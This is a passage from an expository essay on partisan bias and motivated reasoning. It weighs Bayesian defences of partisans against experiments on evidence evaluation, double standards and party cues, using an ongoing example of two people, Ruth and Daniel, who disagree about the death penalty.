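She thinks there is a 5/8 chance that the liberal answer is right on each issue. Then she learns that the right answers are either both liberal or both conservative. This rules out the two mixed combinations, each of which had a probability of 1/4. Of the two remaining possibilities, she thinks both liberal is three times as likely as both conservative, so her confidence in the liberal answer rises to 3/4 on each issue. A conservative with the opposite starting beliefs who learns the same fact becomes equally confident of the conservative answers, even though the fact favours neither side.

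This might happen to someone who starts following politics and becomes convinced that it makes no sense to be liberal about one issue and conservative about the other. But it requires evidence about how the issues are connected, which two studies of deterrence don't provide. The example also assumes that one policy is best, so someone who denies that value questions have correct answers can't use it to defend partisans who disagree about values.

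The effort of examining evidence could produce a similar result. In Vaccari (2024), *Belief patterns with information processing*, two people guess which of two claims is true. One gives the first claim a probability of 0.7, and the other gives it 0.3. Both see a weak piece of evidence for the first claim, which raises their probabilities to 0.78 and 0.39. They can then examine a stronger piece, but doing so takes time or effort.

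Looking at the stronger evidence is hardly worthwhile for the first person, because she is now confident enough that it would probably not change her guess, and she would be only slightly better off if it did. The second person is much less sure, so he looks at it. It goes against the claim, and his probability falls to 0.14. The two are now further apart than when they started, even though each made a sensible decision about what to read.

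To an observer, the second person would seem to be examining only unwelcome evidence. Thomas Kelly discussed this behaviour in a 2008 paper on polarization. People who look harder at unwelcome studies find more faults in them, and they are right to take any real faults into account. But Kelly thought that people who know they do this should be less confident, because they can guess that the studies they didn't examine have faults too.

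That seems fair to say to Daniel. If he found three real problems with Ruth's study, he doesn't have to pretend otherwise, but someone could still ask him how long he spent looking for problems with the studies on his own side.

### Where the starting beliefs come from

The law professor Dan Kahan takes a stricter view of how people should weigh evidence. In "The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm" (2016), he uses Bayes' rule to describe bias. People may start with any prior, he argues, but they should determine the likelihood ratio by criteria that don't depend on what they already believe. They show confirmation bias when they give evidence more weight because it agrees with their prior, and politically motivated reasoning when they do so because it agrees with their political group's position.

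Suppose Daniel reads ten equally good studies, five finding that executions deter murder and five finding that they don't, and each should change his odds by a factor of 3. He gives full weight to the five he agrees with and none to the others. His odds on deterrence start at 1 to 4 and fall to 1 to 972, so he is now almost certain that executions don't deter murder, though the ten studies together should have left his odds unchanged. Someone who began with the opposite belief and did the same would become almost certain that they do.

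Ruth and Daniel gave different probabilities that the study was sound, but they didn't break Kahan's rule, because they used the same likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which didn't depend on either person's prior. They would have broken it only if they had then given the study different weights because of their different opinions of it. Ratings like those from 1979 are hard to interpret because two people can rate a study differently and still weigh it correctly.

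Kahan's rule requires people to set aside their beliefs about the answer, but it can't require them to set aside all their beliefs. Daniel may have learned that murder rates often fall for reasons unconnected with punishment, and so distrust any study that only compares the years before and after a change in the law. That belief should affect how he weighs Ruth's study, but it should count just as much against a before-and-after study that found no deterrence.

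Stanovich objects more to where some priors come from than to people's use of them. He calls a belief a "conviction" if someone holds it because of values or attachment rather than evidence. In his example, a psychology professor has to evaluate a new study of the heritability of intelligence, the extent to which differences in intelligence within a population are associated with genetic differences. The professor knows that earlier research found substantial heritability, but wishes it were zero.

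The professor can properly use a prior to doubt a new study that finds no heritability, since so many others found some. But doubting a study that finds substantial heritability, because the professor thinks it ought to be zero, is what Stanovich calls projecting a conviction. Research can test how heritable a trait is, and wanting the answer to be zero is not evidence that it is.

In a 2021 review of Stanovich's book on myside bias, the philosopher Neil Levy doubts that the bias is irrational. Very few people can assess research on heritability or deterrence for themselves, so it makes sense for the rest to rely on others who seem competent and well-meaning. A belief that looks like a mere conviction may therefore rest on a good deal of indirect evidence, even if the person who holds it can't cite any studies. Stanovich's own research found that intelligent people showed about as much myside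 bias as anyone else. This fits Levy's view, because intelligent people would probably show less of the bias if it were an ordinary failure of reasoning.

Levy's defence doesn't apply to the professor, who knows the research and prefers a different answer. It may well apply to Daniel if his belief that executions don't deter murder comes from criminologists he trusts, but not if it comes from his view that killing prisoners is wrong. The wrongness of executions is no evidence about their effect on the murder rate, though the experiments by Liu and Ditto suggest that people often treat it as if it were.

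Ruth could ask Daniel what he would believe about deterrence if he had no opinion about whether executions were wrong. He might not know, because people seldom remember where a belief came from, and someone who first believed something because of a moral conviction can find real evidence for it over the years.

Researchers have the same difficulty. In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2019) reviewed studies of why Americans disagree about climate change. They concluded that the evidence for motivated reasoning is "not so clear", because the same results would appear if people were trying to be accurate but disagreed about which sources to believe. To find out whether someone's wishes are affecting their judgement, an experimenter needs a situation in which honest differences in belief would not change the result.

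### News that should reveal nothing about its source

The economist Michael Thaler found a way to create one. In the main experiment in *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2022), about 1,000 Americans answered factual questions with numerical answers on politically sensitive subjects such as crime, immigration and racial discrimination. For each question, participants gave the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low, which is the median of their beliefs.

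They then received a message saying that the correct answer was higher than their guess, or that it was lower. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong. Participants didn't know which, and had to say how likely it was that the source was always right.

Suppose a Republican guesses a figure for crime under President Obama, then receives a message that the true figure was higher. By her own account, there was a one in two chance that it was higher, in which case the truthful source would send this message, and a one in two chance that it was lower, in which case the false source would send it. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message should not change her opinion of the source. This is true however high her guess was, because the guess already reflects whatever she believed about crime and Obama.

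On average, participants thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true if it favoured their own party than if it favoured the other. The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. Participants' trust in messages on neutral topics fell in between. They also trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true ones that would have corrected them. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same results.

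This is some of the best evidence that people's political wishes affect how they judge information, though the effect is not very large. If a person thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a source was truthful, and raised it to 54.5 per cent because the message was welcome, the wish would have had the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. But partisans receive many messages, and small shifts in the same direction could add up to a large change in belief. Even in the experiment, participants who changed their guesses after the messages were more likely to move away from the average guess than towards it.

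The weak point of this design is that a participant's guess may not match what she believes. A Republican might give the first number she thinks of, then realise when the message arrives that she expected a higher one. It would then be reasonable for her to trust a message saying that the answer is higher. Thaler checked whether misreported guesses could explain the results and concluded that this was unlikely. It also doesn't matter if some participants wrongly thought that the false source sent messages at random, since it would still have been equally likely to send either message.

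Wishes seem to affect some people's beliefs more than others'. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) reports an experiment with no political content, in which people saw a coloured ball and judged how likely it was that a computer had drawn it from the first of two urns. In some rounds they earned more money if it had come from the first urn, which gave them a reason to hope it had but no evidence that it had. There were two possible accounts of what the urns contained, and what the ball indicated about which urn it came from could depend on which account was true.

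More than 60 per cent of participants considered both accounts, and their answers hardly changed when money was at stake. About 17 per cent picked whichever account fitted best and ignored the other, and money raised this group's confidence in the profitable urn by about 8 percentage points. Ruth and Daniel reasoned in much the same way when they declared one study sound and the other worthless. Someone who says that a study is "probably sound, but perhaps not" may be less influenced by what they want to be true, because they aren't choosing between accepting the study completely and dismissing it.

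### Judging the method before seeing the result

In four experiments with a total of 4,010 participants, the psychologists Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto asked some people to judge a political study's methods before they knew its result, and others to judge them afterwards (*Of preferences and priors*, 2024). People who don't know the result can't be influenced by it, so their ratings show what supporters and opponents think of the method itself.

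One experiment in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) reused the 1979 comparison of ten pairs of neighbouring states. This time the result was always that states with the death penalty had fewer murders. Participants rated features of the study on seven-point scales, such as whether ten pairs of states were enough and whether the murder rate was a good measure of violent crime.

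Among people who had not seen the result, supporters and opponents of the death penalty gave the study much the same ratings. Among people who had seen it, ratings rose by about a quarter of a point for each extra point of support for the death penalty. Nearly all of the difference came from opponents. Strong opponents who knew the result rated the method 0.93 points lower than equally strong opponents who didn't. Among strong supporters, the difference was only 0.16 points and could have been due to chance.

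The effect was weaker when the study was about trigger warnings, which are notices that material may be distressing. In the last experiment, on political bias itself, the effect was about the same for liberals and conservatives.

So people think less of a method when they dislike its result. The worked example gives a reason for caution about calling this bias. Before they knew the result, Ruth and Daniel both gave the study an even chance of being sound. Afterwards, Ruth's probability rose by 0.10 and Daniel's fell by 0.16. A perfectly rational pair would therefore have shown the same general pattern as the participants, including a drop for the unwelcome result that was larger than the rise for the welcome one.

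Celniker has two replies. The first is that participants were judging specific features of the study, and a surprising result isn't a reason to change one's mind about those. It may suggest a mistake somewhere in the study, as with the thermometer. But the study compared ten pairs of states, and whether that is enough doesn't depend on what it found. The argument is strong, but some of the questions were more general, including one on how valid the results were. People who gave a low rating on one question also tended to give low ratings on the others, so many may have been reporting an overall impression of the study.

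The other reply is that what people wanted mattered as well as what they expected. Before the experiment, participants said whether they supported the death penalty and whether they thought it deterred crime. The Bayesian defence covers only the belief about deterrence, because wanting the death penalty is no reason to think a study of it is sound. Celniker and Ditto report in *Of preferences and priors* that preferences and beliefs each had a separate effect on the ratings across the four experiments. In the first death penalty experiment, though, the separate effect of preferences was not quite statistically significant. Preferences and beliefs are also so closely related that one question about each may not separate them completely.

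Together, these replies make it very likely that wishes affected some of the ratings. They don't show that every opponent who gave the study a low mark was biased, or how much of the average drop came from wishes rather than reasonable surprise.

People who judged an unwelcome study's method before seeing its result tended to find the study somewhat more credible than people who saw the result first. They also changed their opinions slightly more, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the four experiments. Celniker isn't sure why the effect wasn't larger. People who judged the method first may have felt that they had already been fair to the study and were now free to reject it.

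Ruth and Daniel could still use the method themselves. Ruth could describe how the researchers compared the states and ask Daniel what he thought of the comparison before telling him the result. If he said it sounded reasonable, then found serious problems with the sample once he heard the result, he would at least have to explain what had changed. She would have to let him test her the same way. Few people seem likely to volunteer for this. Celniker cites a 2022 study by Fath and colleagues in which people agreed that they ought to avoid information that might bias them, but very few did so when they had the chance.

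Neither design would work for the question of whether murderers deserve to die. Thaler's design requires a correct number for the truthful source to report. There may be no correct answer about what murderers deserve, and if there is one, the experimenter doesn't know it. Celniker and Ditto's design requires a result that can be hidden while people judge the researchers' methods. A moral argument is harder to separate from its conclusion, because people often judge a moral principle partly by what it implies, and many philosophers think they are right to. For example, most people will reject a principle if it implies that it is acceptable to execute an innocent person to calm a mob, and we don't usually call them biased for judging the principle by that implication.

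## Testing for double standards by swapping sides

Ruth can't check Daniel's view of what murderers deserve against a known answer, but she can ask whether he judges the same conduct differently depending on which side it helps. Suppose a Republican governor defies a court by carrying out an execution the court has postponed. Daniel calls this an abuse of power. Ruth suspects he would have made excuses for a Democratic governor who defied a court by refusing to carry out an execution.

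### How the test works

Psychologists can turn a suspicion like this into an experiment, the matched-information test, in which people judge the same material, altered only in which political side it helps. Ruth's two governors differ in more than their party, since one of them has had a man killed, so a researcher would choose a simpler case:

1. Describe a governor who refuses a court's order to release some prison records. Make two versions, changing only the governor's party.
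2. Give each participant one version, chosen at random.
3. Ask how serious an abuse of power this was, on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Compare Democrats who read about a Republican governor with Democrats who read about a Democratic one. Then do the same for Republicans.

A test for double standards has to compare people on the same side. If Democrats condemn a Republican governor and Republicans defend him, each group might be applying a rule that it would apply to anyone. But if Democrats give the Republican governor 7 on average and the Democratic governor 4, their ratings differ within the same party. The versions were randomly assigned, so the Democrats who read one should be much like those who read the other, and only the governor's party is left to explain the gap.

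The test can reveal a double standard even if nobody knows how serious the abuse really was. If the right rating is 7, Democrats were too easy on their own governor, and if it is 4, they were too hard on the other party's. Even if there is no right rating, they used two standards for the same conduct. Ditto and colleagues connect this reasoning to invariance, the principle of rational choice that a judgement shouldn't change when only irrelevant details change. Researchers who study discrimination rely on the same principle when they send employers identical job applications under different names.

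Even when the test works perfectly, it can't show which individuals would have changed their answer, because each person sees only one version. A gap between the averages also doesn't show whether people were too kind to their own side or too harsh on the other. A third version that left out the governor's party would help show which it was.

### Protests, ballots and campaign tricks

In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues applied the test to what people see. About 200 Americans played jurors in a case where protesters were suing the police for breaking up their demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened people and blocked them from entering a building. The protesters said they had only been making their case with some passion.

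All the jurors watched the same video. Half believed it showed opponents of abortion outside an abortion clinic, and the other half believed it showed people outside a college recruitment centre protesting against the military's ban on openly gay soldiers. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, the researchers couldn't find stock footage that suited both stories, because the two kinds of protester tend to look very different. They instead cut the video from 90 minutes of film of the demonstrations around a visit by the Westboro Baptist Church, an anti-gay group, and checked that judges and lawyers would believe either story.

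Kahan and colleagues grouped the jurors by their values and not by their party. One scale ran from respect for traditional hierarchies to a preference for equality, and the other from putting the community first to putting the individual first. These are the percentages in each group who said that the protesters had blocked pedestrians:

| Jurors' values | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment centre |
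|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy and community | 39 | 74 |
| Equality and the individual | 76 | 45 |
| Hierarchy and the individual | 62 | 83 |
| Equality and community | 56 | 35 |

Each percentage comes from about 25 people on average, so the exact figures are rough, but the reversal between the first two groups is clear. Jurors who valued hierarchy and community were nearly twice as likely to see blocking when they thought the protesters were defending gay soldiers. Those who valued equality and the individual were much more likely to see it when they thought the protesters opposed abortion.

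Some jurors may have disagreed about what "block" means, since a person can stand in someone's way without stopping them from getting past. But that wouldn't explain why jurors with the same values applied the word more readily to one protest than to the other.

Blocking is a matter of fact, and so is what a voter meant by a mark on a ballot, though often nobody can find out. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate election, Al Franken beat Norm Coleman by 312 votes after the two campaigns had challenged more than 6,600 ballots. For *In the Eye of the Beholder?* (2011), Kopko, McKinnon Bryner and colleagues asked 340 students at Ohio State University to rule on ballots modelled on those. The students learned which candidate was challenging the original decision about each ballot, then accepted or rejected the challenge. Every ballot came in two versions, which differed only in whether the Republican or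 the Democrat made the challenge.

Overall, the students' own party made no difference to their rulings. It did matter when the ballots named real candidates from a recent, very close local race for Congress, presumably because students cared more about who won. Kopko and colleagues estimated that a strong Republican had a 37 per cent chance of accepting a Republican's challenge when the candidates were invented, and 46 per cent when they were real. For a strong Democrat ruling on a Democrat's challenge, the chance rose from 38 to 45 per cent.

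The instructions mattered too. Some students had rules based on Minnesota's, with pictures of valid and invalid ballots. Others had vaguer rules based on North Carolina's, which mostly repeated that a ballot should count unless it was impossible to tell what the voter intended. When the candidates were real, students with the vaguer rules favoured their own party, while any favouritism among students with the pictures was too small to distinguish from chance. People seem to need some room for interpretation to favour their own side, which fits Kunda's view of motivated reasoning.

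Claassen and Ensley (2016) asked 549 people about conduct that few would defend in principle. The title of their article mentions partisans who steal yard signs, the placards Americans put outside their houses at election time. According to Ditto (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, people judged the same dirty campaign trick as more wrong when the opposing party used it than when their own party did. Someone who believes that the other party cheats more has a good reason to expect more thefts from it, but that belief is a poor reason to think each theft is worse.

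### When the principle itself changes

People who excuse their own party's sign thieves presumably still think stealing is wrong. Uhlmann, Pizarro, Tannenbaum and Ditto (2009) tested whether people change even their moral principles depending on who is affected.

They used the footbridge dilemma, about pushing a large man into the path of a runaway trolley. In one version the man was called Tyrone Payton, and his death would save 100 members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other he was called Chip Ellsworth III, and his death would save 100 members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The story didn't mention anyone's race, but most Americans would guess that Tyrone was black and Chip was white.

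Liberals were less willing to sacrifice Tyrone than Chip. When the victim was Tyrone, they were also less inclined to agree with the general principle that saving more lives can justify the death of an innocent person. The name made no difference to conservatives. In another experiment, participants judged soldiers who had unintentionally killed civilians. Ditto and colleagues report that conservatives were significantly more forgiving when the soldiers were American than when they were Iraqi, while the soldiers' nationality made no difference to liberals.

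These experiments bear more directly on values than the others, because participants knew who would die and how many people would live, so they had no facts left to argue about. Philosophers have disagreed about the footbridge for decades, and the question may have no correct answer. But someone who thinks that numbers justify killing Chip, and that nothing could justify killing Tyrone, doesn't really hold either principle. They reached their conclusion some other way and then picked a principle to fit it.

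The liberal participants don't seem to have thought that race should affect the answer, though a person could hold that view, perhaps because black Americans have too often been the ones whom others chose to sacrifice. When Uhlmann and colleagues gave people both versions one after the other, liberals showed the usual difference on whichever version they read first, then answered the second the same way. If they had thought race was relevant, they could have changed their answer. They may have kept it only to avoid looking inconsistent, but then they must have expected a different answer to look inconsistent.

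This is strong evidence that partisans can be biased about values. The order of two stories changed what people said about killing an innocent man, and they then treated their answer as a general principle. The way they reached their opinion was faulty, whatever the right answer about the footbridge is.

### The results of 51 experiments

Ditto and colleagues combined the results of 51 matched-information tests with 18,815 participants, all in the United States. They left out experiments whose two versions were only loosely alike, such as those using different essays for each side. They also left out experiments that measured only people's general opinions after reading something, because those opinions depend partly on prior beliefs. A judgement about a study's methods, or about a particular policy or act, is harder to explain by prior beliefs.

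They expressed each result as a correlation, r. If r is 0, people rate the friendly and unfriendly versions equally on average. If r is 1, the version they saw completely determines their rating. Across all 51 experiments, r was .245, so the version accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in people's ratings.

It may be easier to picture two people on the same side, one who saw the friendly version and one who saw the unfriendly version. Without bias, the first would give the higher rating half the time. The last column below shows roughly how often the first person would rate higher at each value of r, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve and that equal numbers of people saw each version.

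| Judgement | Participants | r | Friendly version rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest video | 200 | .366 | 71% |
| Campaign trick | 549 | .194 | 61% |
| Disputed ballots | 100 | .041 | 52% |
| All 51 experiments | 18,815 | .245 | 64% |

The bias is real but modest. The effect was statistically significant in 39 of the 51 experiments, though its size ranged from almost zero to an r of about .7. The true average may be somewhat lower than .245, because the nine unpublished studies averaged .139, compared with .266 for the published ones.

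People used to political arguments may find 64 per cent surprisingly low. Ditto and colleagues suggest that bias looks subtler in the laboratory than in life because experimenters try to separate what people want from what they already believe. Outside the laboratory, the two usually work together. A Democrat who hears about a Republican tax plan both expects it to be bad and wants it to be. The experiments also gave people no choice about what to read, so they did not measure any bias in how people choose their sources.

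The average was .235 for liberals and .255 for conservatives, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. So neither Ruth nor Daniel can use these experiments to argue that the other's side is the biased one.

### Baron and Jost's objections

Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected to nearly all of this in *False Equivalence* (2019). They argued that the experiments covered an unrepresentative set of topics, that the participants may have been reasoning well, and that psychologists were too ready to treat the two sides as equally biased.

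The choice of topics matters because the results varied widely between them. In one experiment on health care policy, the bias was r = .449 for conservatives and .106 for liberals. In another, on several social policies, it was .536 for liberals, while conservatives, if anything, preferred the version that went against them. Baron and Jost suspected that researchers had chosen topics likely to provoke both sides, which would make the two sides' averages similar.

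Ditto answered that the topics included most of the major American political disputes, from abortion and guns to welfare, immigration and the climate. Most of the researchers had not set out to compare liberals with conservatives, and many had not reported separate results for them, so they had little reason to choose topics that would make the two sides look equally biased. He also doubted that anyone could define the range of political opinions well enough to sample it representatively. He is probably right, but this supports Baron and Jost as much as it supports him. If nobody can say what a representative set of topics would be, an average over 51 experiments can't show that liberals and conservatives are equally biased in general. Ditto now says that asking which side is more biased is too simple, and that researchers should ask when and about what each side is biased.

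The objection about reasoning is more serious, because it would apply even if the topics were perfect. As the calculations with Bayes' rule showed, people with different starting beliefs can reasonably give the same study different ratings. Viewers who disagree about what the protest video shows can be defended in a similar way. Someone who remembers the blockades of American abortion clinics in the 1980s might reasonably suspect that an unclear scene outside a clinic shows another blockade, while someone who knows only peaceful opponents of abortion might reasonably interpret it as a peaceful protest.

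Ditto replies that this kind of defence becomes far-fetched when the belief is vague and the judgement is specific. Believing that "my side has better people" doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular person was standing in a doorway. He gives the ballots, the campaign tricks and the protest as three cases where a rational explanation is implausible.

He is right about the campaign tricks, where participants already knew what had happened and only had to judge how wrong it was. His case is weaker for the protest, because beliefs about what protesters usually do are relevant to an unclear video. Accepting a mark for one candidate and rejecting it for another would indeed be hard to excuse, but the ballots are a poor example because Kopko and colleagues found no such tendency overall. In Ditto's own meta-analysis, their experiment had an r of .041, which could easily be chance.

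Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, propose a different way to separate motives from reasonable beliefs: changing the order in which people receive the same information. A perfectly rational person would reach the same opinion either way, but someone who first learns which answer suits their party may read everything afterwards with that answer in mind.

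Baron and Jost's remaining objection is that treating liberals and conservatives as equally biased is a false equivalence. They think the evidence as a whole shows that liberals have better habits of reasoning, and that it makes no sense to discuss bias without standards of accuracy and consistency. If they mean that a finding of bias requires both standards, the matched-information test is a counterexample, because it uses only consistency. Ditto also argues that bias and inaccuracy don't always occur together. If liberals accepted weak studies of climate change as readily as strong ones, so long as the studies found that the climate was warming, they would be biased in favour of something true. So even if liberals and conservatives are equally biased, their opinions may not be equally good.

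### Whether popular agreement settles what counts as bias

Ditto also appeals to public opinion. He and his colleagues described an experimental result to 401 American workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked whether it demonstrated bias. Each person saw one of four results. In these, people had:

- thought better of a study's methods when it supported their political views
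- approved of a policy more when their own party proposed it
- judged their own side's behaviour by more lenient standards
- rated an essay more highly when a man had written it than when a woman had.

More than 90 per cent called each result bias, and liberals and conservatives were equally likely to do so. The figures were still between 83 and 93 per cent after an adjustment for people who might have felt pressured to give that answer.

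This is good evidence about what most people mean by "bias", but it doesn't refute Baron and Jost. If 90 per cent of people said that a coin was more likely to land heads after five tails in a row, they would still be wrong. Whether a person may doubt a study because of its result is also a question about probability, and few people have had reason to think it through. The 98 per cent who saw bias in the ratings of a study's methods may not have considered that a surprising result can be a sign of a mistake.

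People also don't always hold themselves to the standards they endorse in a survey. In Cusimano and Lombrozo's studies, participants approved of a newly married man who ignored the evidence about his chances of divorce. Many of them would presumably have said that ignoring evidence was biased if asked in general terms.

But the survey matters more for questions of value than for questions of probability. Someone who denies that there are correct answers about values will probably think that norms such as "judge like cases alike" have authority only because people accept them. On that view, a norm can have no better support than widespread acceptance, so it would be odd for them to dismiss it. The survey also suggests that Daniel probably accepts the norm already, and if he does, Ruth can hold him to it without proving it correct.

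### Deciding which cases are alike

If Ruth puts her suspicion about the two governors to Daniel, he can easily reply that one defied a court to kill a man and the other defied a court to spare one. He thinks this difference matters more than anything else about the two cases, so he judges them differently.

The reply is fair, and it exposes the test's main weakness. The two versions have to be alike in every way that matters, but people with different values disagree about what matters, so a researcher who calls two cases "identical apart from the politics" may already have adopted one side's view of what matters.

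How much this weakens an experiment depends on what the participants had to judge. Kahan and colleagues asked whether the protesters had blocked people's way. A juror may think one cause was noble and the other wicked, but that has no bearing on whether there was room to walk past. Under the law in question, jurors also had to ignore the cause, so for them the two protests really were alike. Kahan and colleagues explain that American governments may not restrict expression because people dislike the idea behind it, but may restrict conduct for reasons unrelated to the idea. For example, a city can ban sleeping in a park to protect the grass, even when the sleepers are protesting against homelessness.

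*Double Standards in Judging Collective Action* (Reimer, Branković and colleagues, 2025) examines judgments that depend more on values. In June 2022, shortly before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, 733 Americans judged which of 25 controversial actions were acceptable means of protest. Some participants judged protesters who wanted to restrict abortion, and others judged protesters who opposed restrictions. Both liberals and conservatives accepted more from the protesters they agreed with, but the difference was 0.90 standard deviations for liberals and 0.24 for conservatives. In an earlier experiment about cutting police budgets, liberals again accepted more from their own side, while conservatives found both sides' protests equally unacceptable.

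Reimer and colleagues define a double standard as judging the same action differently because of who is protesting or what they are protesting about. By that definition, liberals had the larger double standard. But nearly everyone would accept protesters blocking a road to stop a massacre but not to complain about parking fines, and nobody would call that a bias. Liberals who believe that banning abortion is a grave injustice and that grave injustices justify disruption are applying a single standard, as are conservatives who think that order matters more than almost any cause. Similarly, Richardson (2022), in *Standing up or giving up*, found that liberals rated Black Lives Matter protests as more moral than conservatives did, and that the two groups' different moral values partly explained the gap.

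This defence would also appeal to a biased person, though. Suppose Daniel sees both versions of the protest and says that the police should have cleared the protesters from the clinic but left the ones at the recruitment centre alone. He explains that patients going to a doctor are more vulnerable than people going to join the army. His explanation would sound the same whether it was a principled distinction or an excuse.

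A principled distinction has to be general. It has to identify a feature of the case that anyone could recognise, without referring to whose side benefits, and it has to apply wherever that feature turns up. Daniel's explanation passes the first part, because "patients" doesn't mean "people I agree with". Ruth can't tell whether it passes the second part from the two protests alone, because the place and the cause changed together. She needs a second swap that keeps the place and changes the cause:

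| Protest that blocks the entrance | If Daniel cares about patients | If Daniel cares about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents of abortion, at an abortion clinic | Clear them away | Clear them away |
| Supporters of gay soldiers, at a recruitment centre | Leave them alone | Leave them alone |
| Supporters of abortion rights, at a clinic that counsels pregnant women against abortion | Clear them away | Leave them alone |
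| Opponents of gay soldiers, at a recruitment centre | Leave them alone | Clear them away |

Only the last two protests can separate the explanations. If Daniel would protect the patients of a clinic he disapproves of, Ruth should believe him, even if she thinks recruits deserve the same protection. If he wouldn't, his concern for patients was probably an excuse. She will learn more if she asks about the new cases before he works out what she is testing.

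Daniel could still answer that the counselling clinic doesn't offer real medical treatment, so its visitors aren't patients. That might be true, and Ruth could test it by asking about a dentist's surgery. Some moral questions are complicated, so a person who draws several distinctions isn't necessarily making excuses. But if he thinks of each distinction only when he needs it, and every one helps his side, it's hard to believe that they are guiding his judgement.

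Swapping sides cannot test one distinction, between just and unjust causes. Daniel might say that protesters may block a door only if their cause is just. Changing the cause then changes what he says matters. This would be a terrible rule for the police, who would have to use their own politics to decide whether to clear a doorway, but it is a consistent moral view, and people who admire the civil rights movement's sit-ins may hold something like it. If Daniel really holds this view, the charge of a double standard fails, and Ruth would have to argue with him about abortion instead.

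Daniel has not said anything like that about the governors. He said that it is worse to defy a court in order to kill someone than to spare someone. So Ruth could ask him about a Republican governor who defies a court to save a prisoner Daniel has no sympathy for, such as a policeman who murdered a suspect. If Daniel calls that an abuse of power, he will have to explain why he would forgive a Democrat for sparing a prisoner. If he is as forgiving as he would be towards a Democrat, Ruth was wrong about him.

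## Judging reliance on one's own party

Swapping the parties reveals a double standard only if the party shouldn't affect the judgement. A governor's party doesn't make defying a court any better or worse. But suppose Daniel supports a complicated, 200-page plan to reform prison sentences as soon as he learns that most Democrats in the legislature do. Ruth says he is just following his party. He could answer that he doesn't have time to read the plan, and that people who share his goals have read it and like it.

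### Cohen's welfare experiments

Ditto and colleagues treat people's preference for their own party's welfare policies as partisan bias. The experiments behind that example also fit Daniel's answer. Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003) reported four of them. In one, students with strong liberal or conservative views read an invented newspaper report about a state welfare programme. Some read about a generous programme, which paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with full medical insurance and two years of college fees. Others read about a harsh one, which paid $250 a month and stopped after 18 months. No real American programme was more generous than the first or harsher than the second.

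The report also said that 95 per cent of Democrats in the House of Representatives supported the programme and only 10 per cent of Republicans did, or the reverse. Students then rated their own support from 1 to 7:

| | Generous programme | Harsh programme |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, when Democrats supported it | 5.22 | 5.70 |
| Liberals, when Republicans supported it | 3.75 | 2.55 |
| Conservatives, when Republicans supported it | 6.13 | 4.86 |
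| Conservatives, when Democrats supported it | 2.38 | 3.00 |

Each average comes from only about nine students, but the differences are very large. Liberals liked a harsh programme with Democratic support much better than a generous one with Republican support.

The liberals could tell the programmes apart. Another group of liberals, who read about them without any mention of the parties, rated the generous one 4.75 and the harsh one 3.31. Conservatives who compared the two side by side preferred the harsh one, but preferred the generous one if they learned that Republicans supported it.

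This can look like loyalty overriding content, especially since the students didn't think it had happened. They said that the details of the programme had influenced them a good deal (5.71 out of 7) and the views of typical Democrats or Republicans much less (3.25). In a later experiment, liberals thought their party's politicians influenced other Democrats more than themselves, and that Republicans were the most easily influenced of all.

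But the students may also have been using the endorsement as evidence. Cohen points out that people can usually expect others in their political group to share their values on the issues the group cares about. A liberal who learns that nearly every Democrat in the House supports a harsh programme might suppose the report left something out, such as that the only alternative was no programme. The students hadn't skipped the details, either. In the experiments that tested their memory, those who knew the parties' positions remembered as much about the policies as those who didn't.

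One unexpected result fits this explanation rather well. Students gave higher ratings to programmes that went against the supporting party's usual line, so conservatives liked the generous programme better than the harsh one when Republicans supported it. We learn more from an endorsement when we would have expected the endorser to object.

The last experiment is harder to interpret. Liberals read about a job-training programme for people on welfare, then wrote an editorial for or against it. When the parties weren't mentioned, 76 per cent wrote in favour, but 71 per cent of those told that Democrats opposed the programme wrote against it. Those told of the opposition also imagined the programme differently, with 54 per cent describing it as mostly harsh, for instance as pushing people into menial work, compared with 16 per cent of the others. That could be a sensible inference, because politicians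 who usually want to help the poor may oppose a jobs programme if the jobs are bad.

However, the editorials also appealed to different values. Students who knew that Democrats opposed the programme emphasised relieving hardship more and personal responsibility less. The party's opposition may be evidence about the jobs, but it is hardly evidence about how much personal responsibility matters. The students may only have chosen arguments to suit their conclusion, as editorial writers do, but then their stated reasons weren't what had convinced them.

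These were small groups of undergraduates. They always learned both parties' positions together, so they could have been moving away from the other party rather than following their own. But people outside the laboratory seem to do something similar. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, found that when Finnish governments reformed welfare, voters' preferences shifted in response to measures their own parties had introduced.

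### When shared values are a reason for trust

Rini (2017), in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology*, argued that believing people on one's own side more readily isn't always an intellectual fault. The argument applies to questions that partly depend on values. If Daniel thinks his party is generally right about what matters, he has a reason to think it better than the other party at answering questions that depend on what matters. The argument doesn't justify a liberal in ignoring a conservative physicist and asking a liberal journalist about physics.

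Such questions can look purely factual. In *Asymmetrical Irrationality*, McKenna explains Rini's example of whether crime is rising. Answering it requires deciding what counts as a crime and how to measure the amount of crime. Suppose that in one year murders in Ruth and Daniel's state fell from 500 to 450, while cases of shoplifting rose from 60,000 to 66,000. The total number of crimes went up. But if a murder counts for more than 120 cases of shoplifting, the 50 fewer murders outweigh the 6,000 extra thefts, and crime went down. Nobody can work out from police records alone how many thefts are as bad as a murder.

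So if Daniel has no time to study the figures, it makes sense for him to ask someone who would weigh them as he would. When that person says crime is falling, it is probably falling in the sense Daniel cares about.

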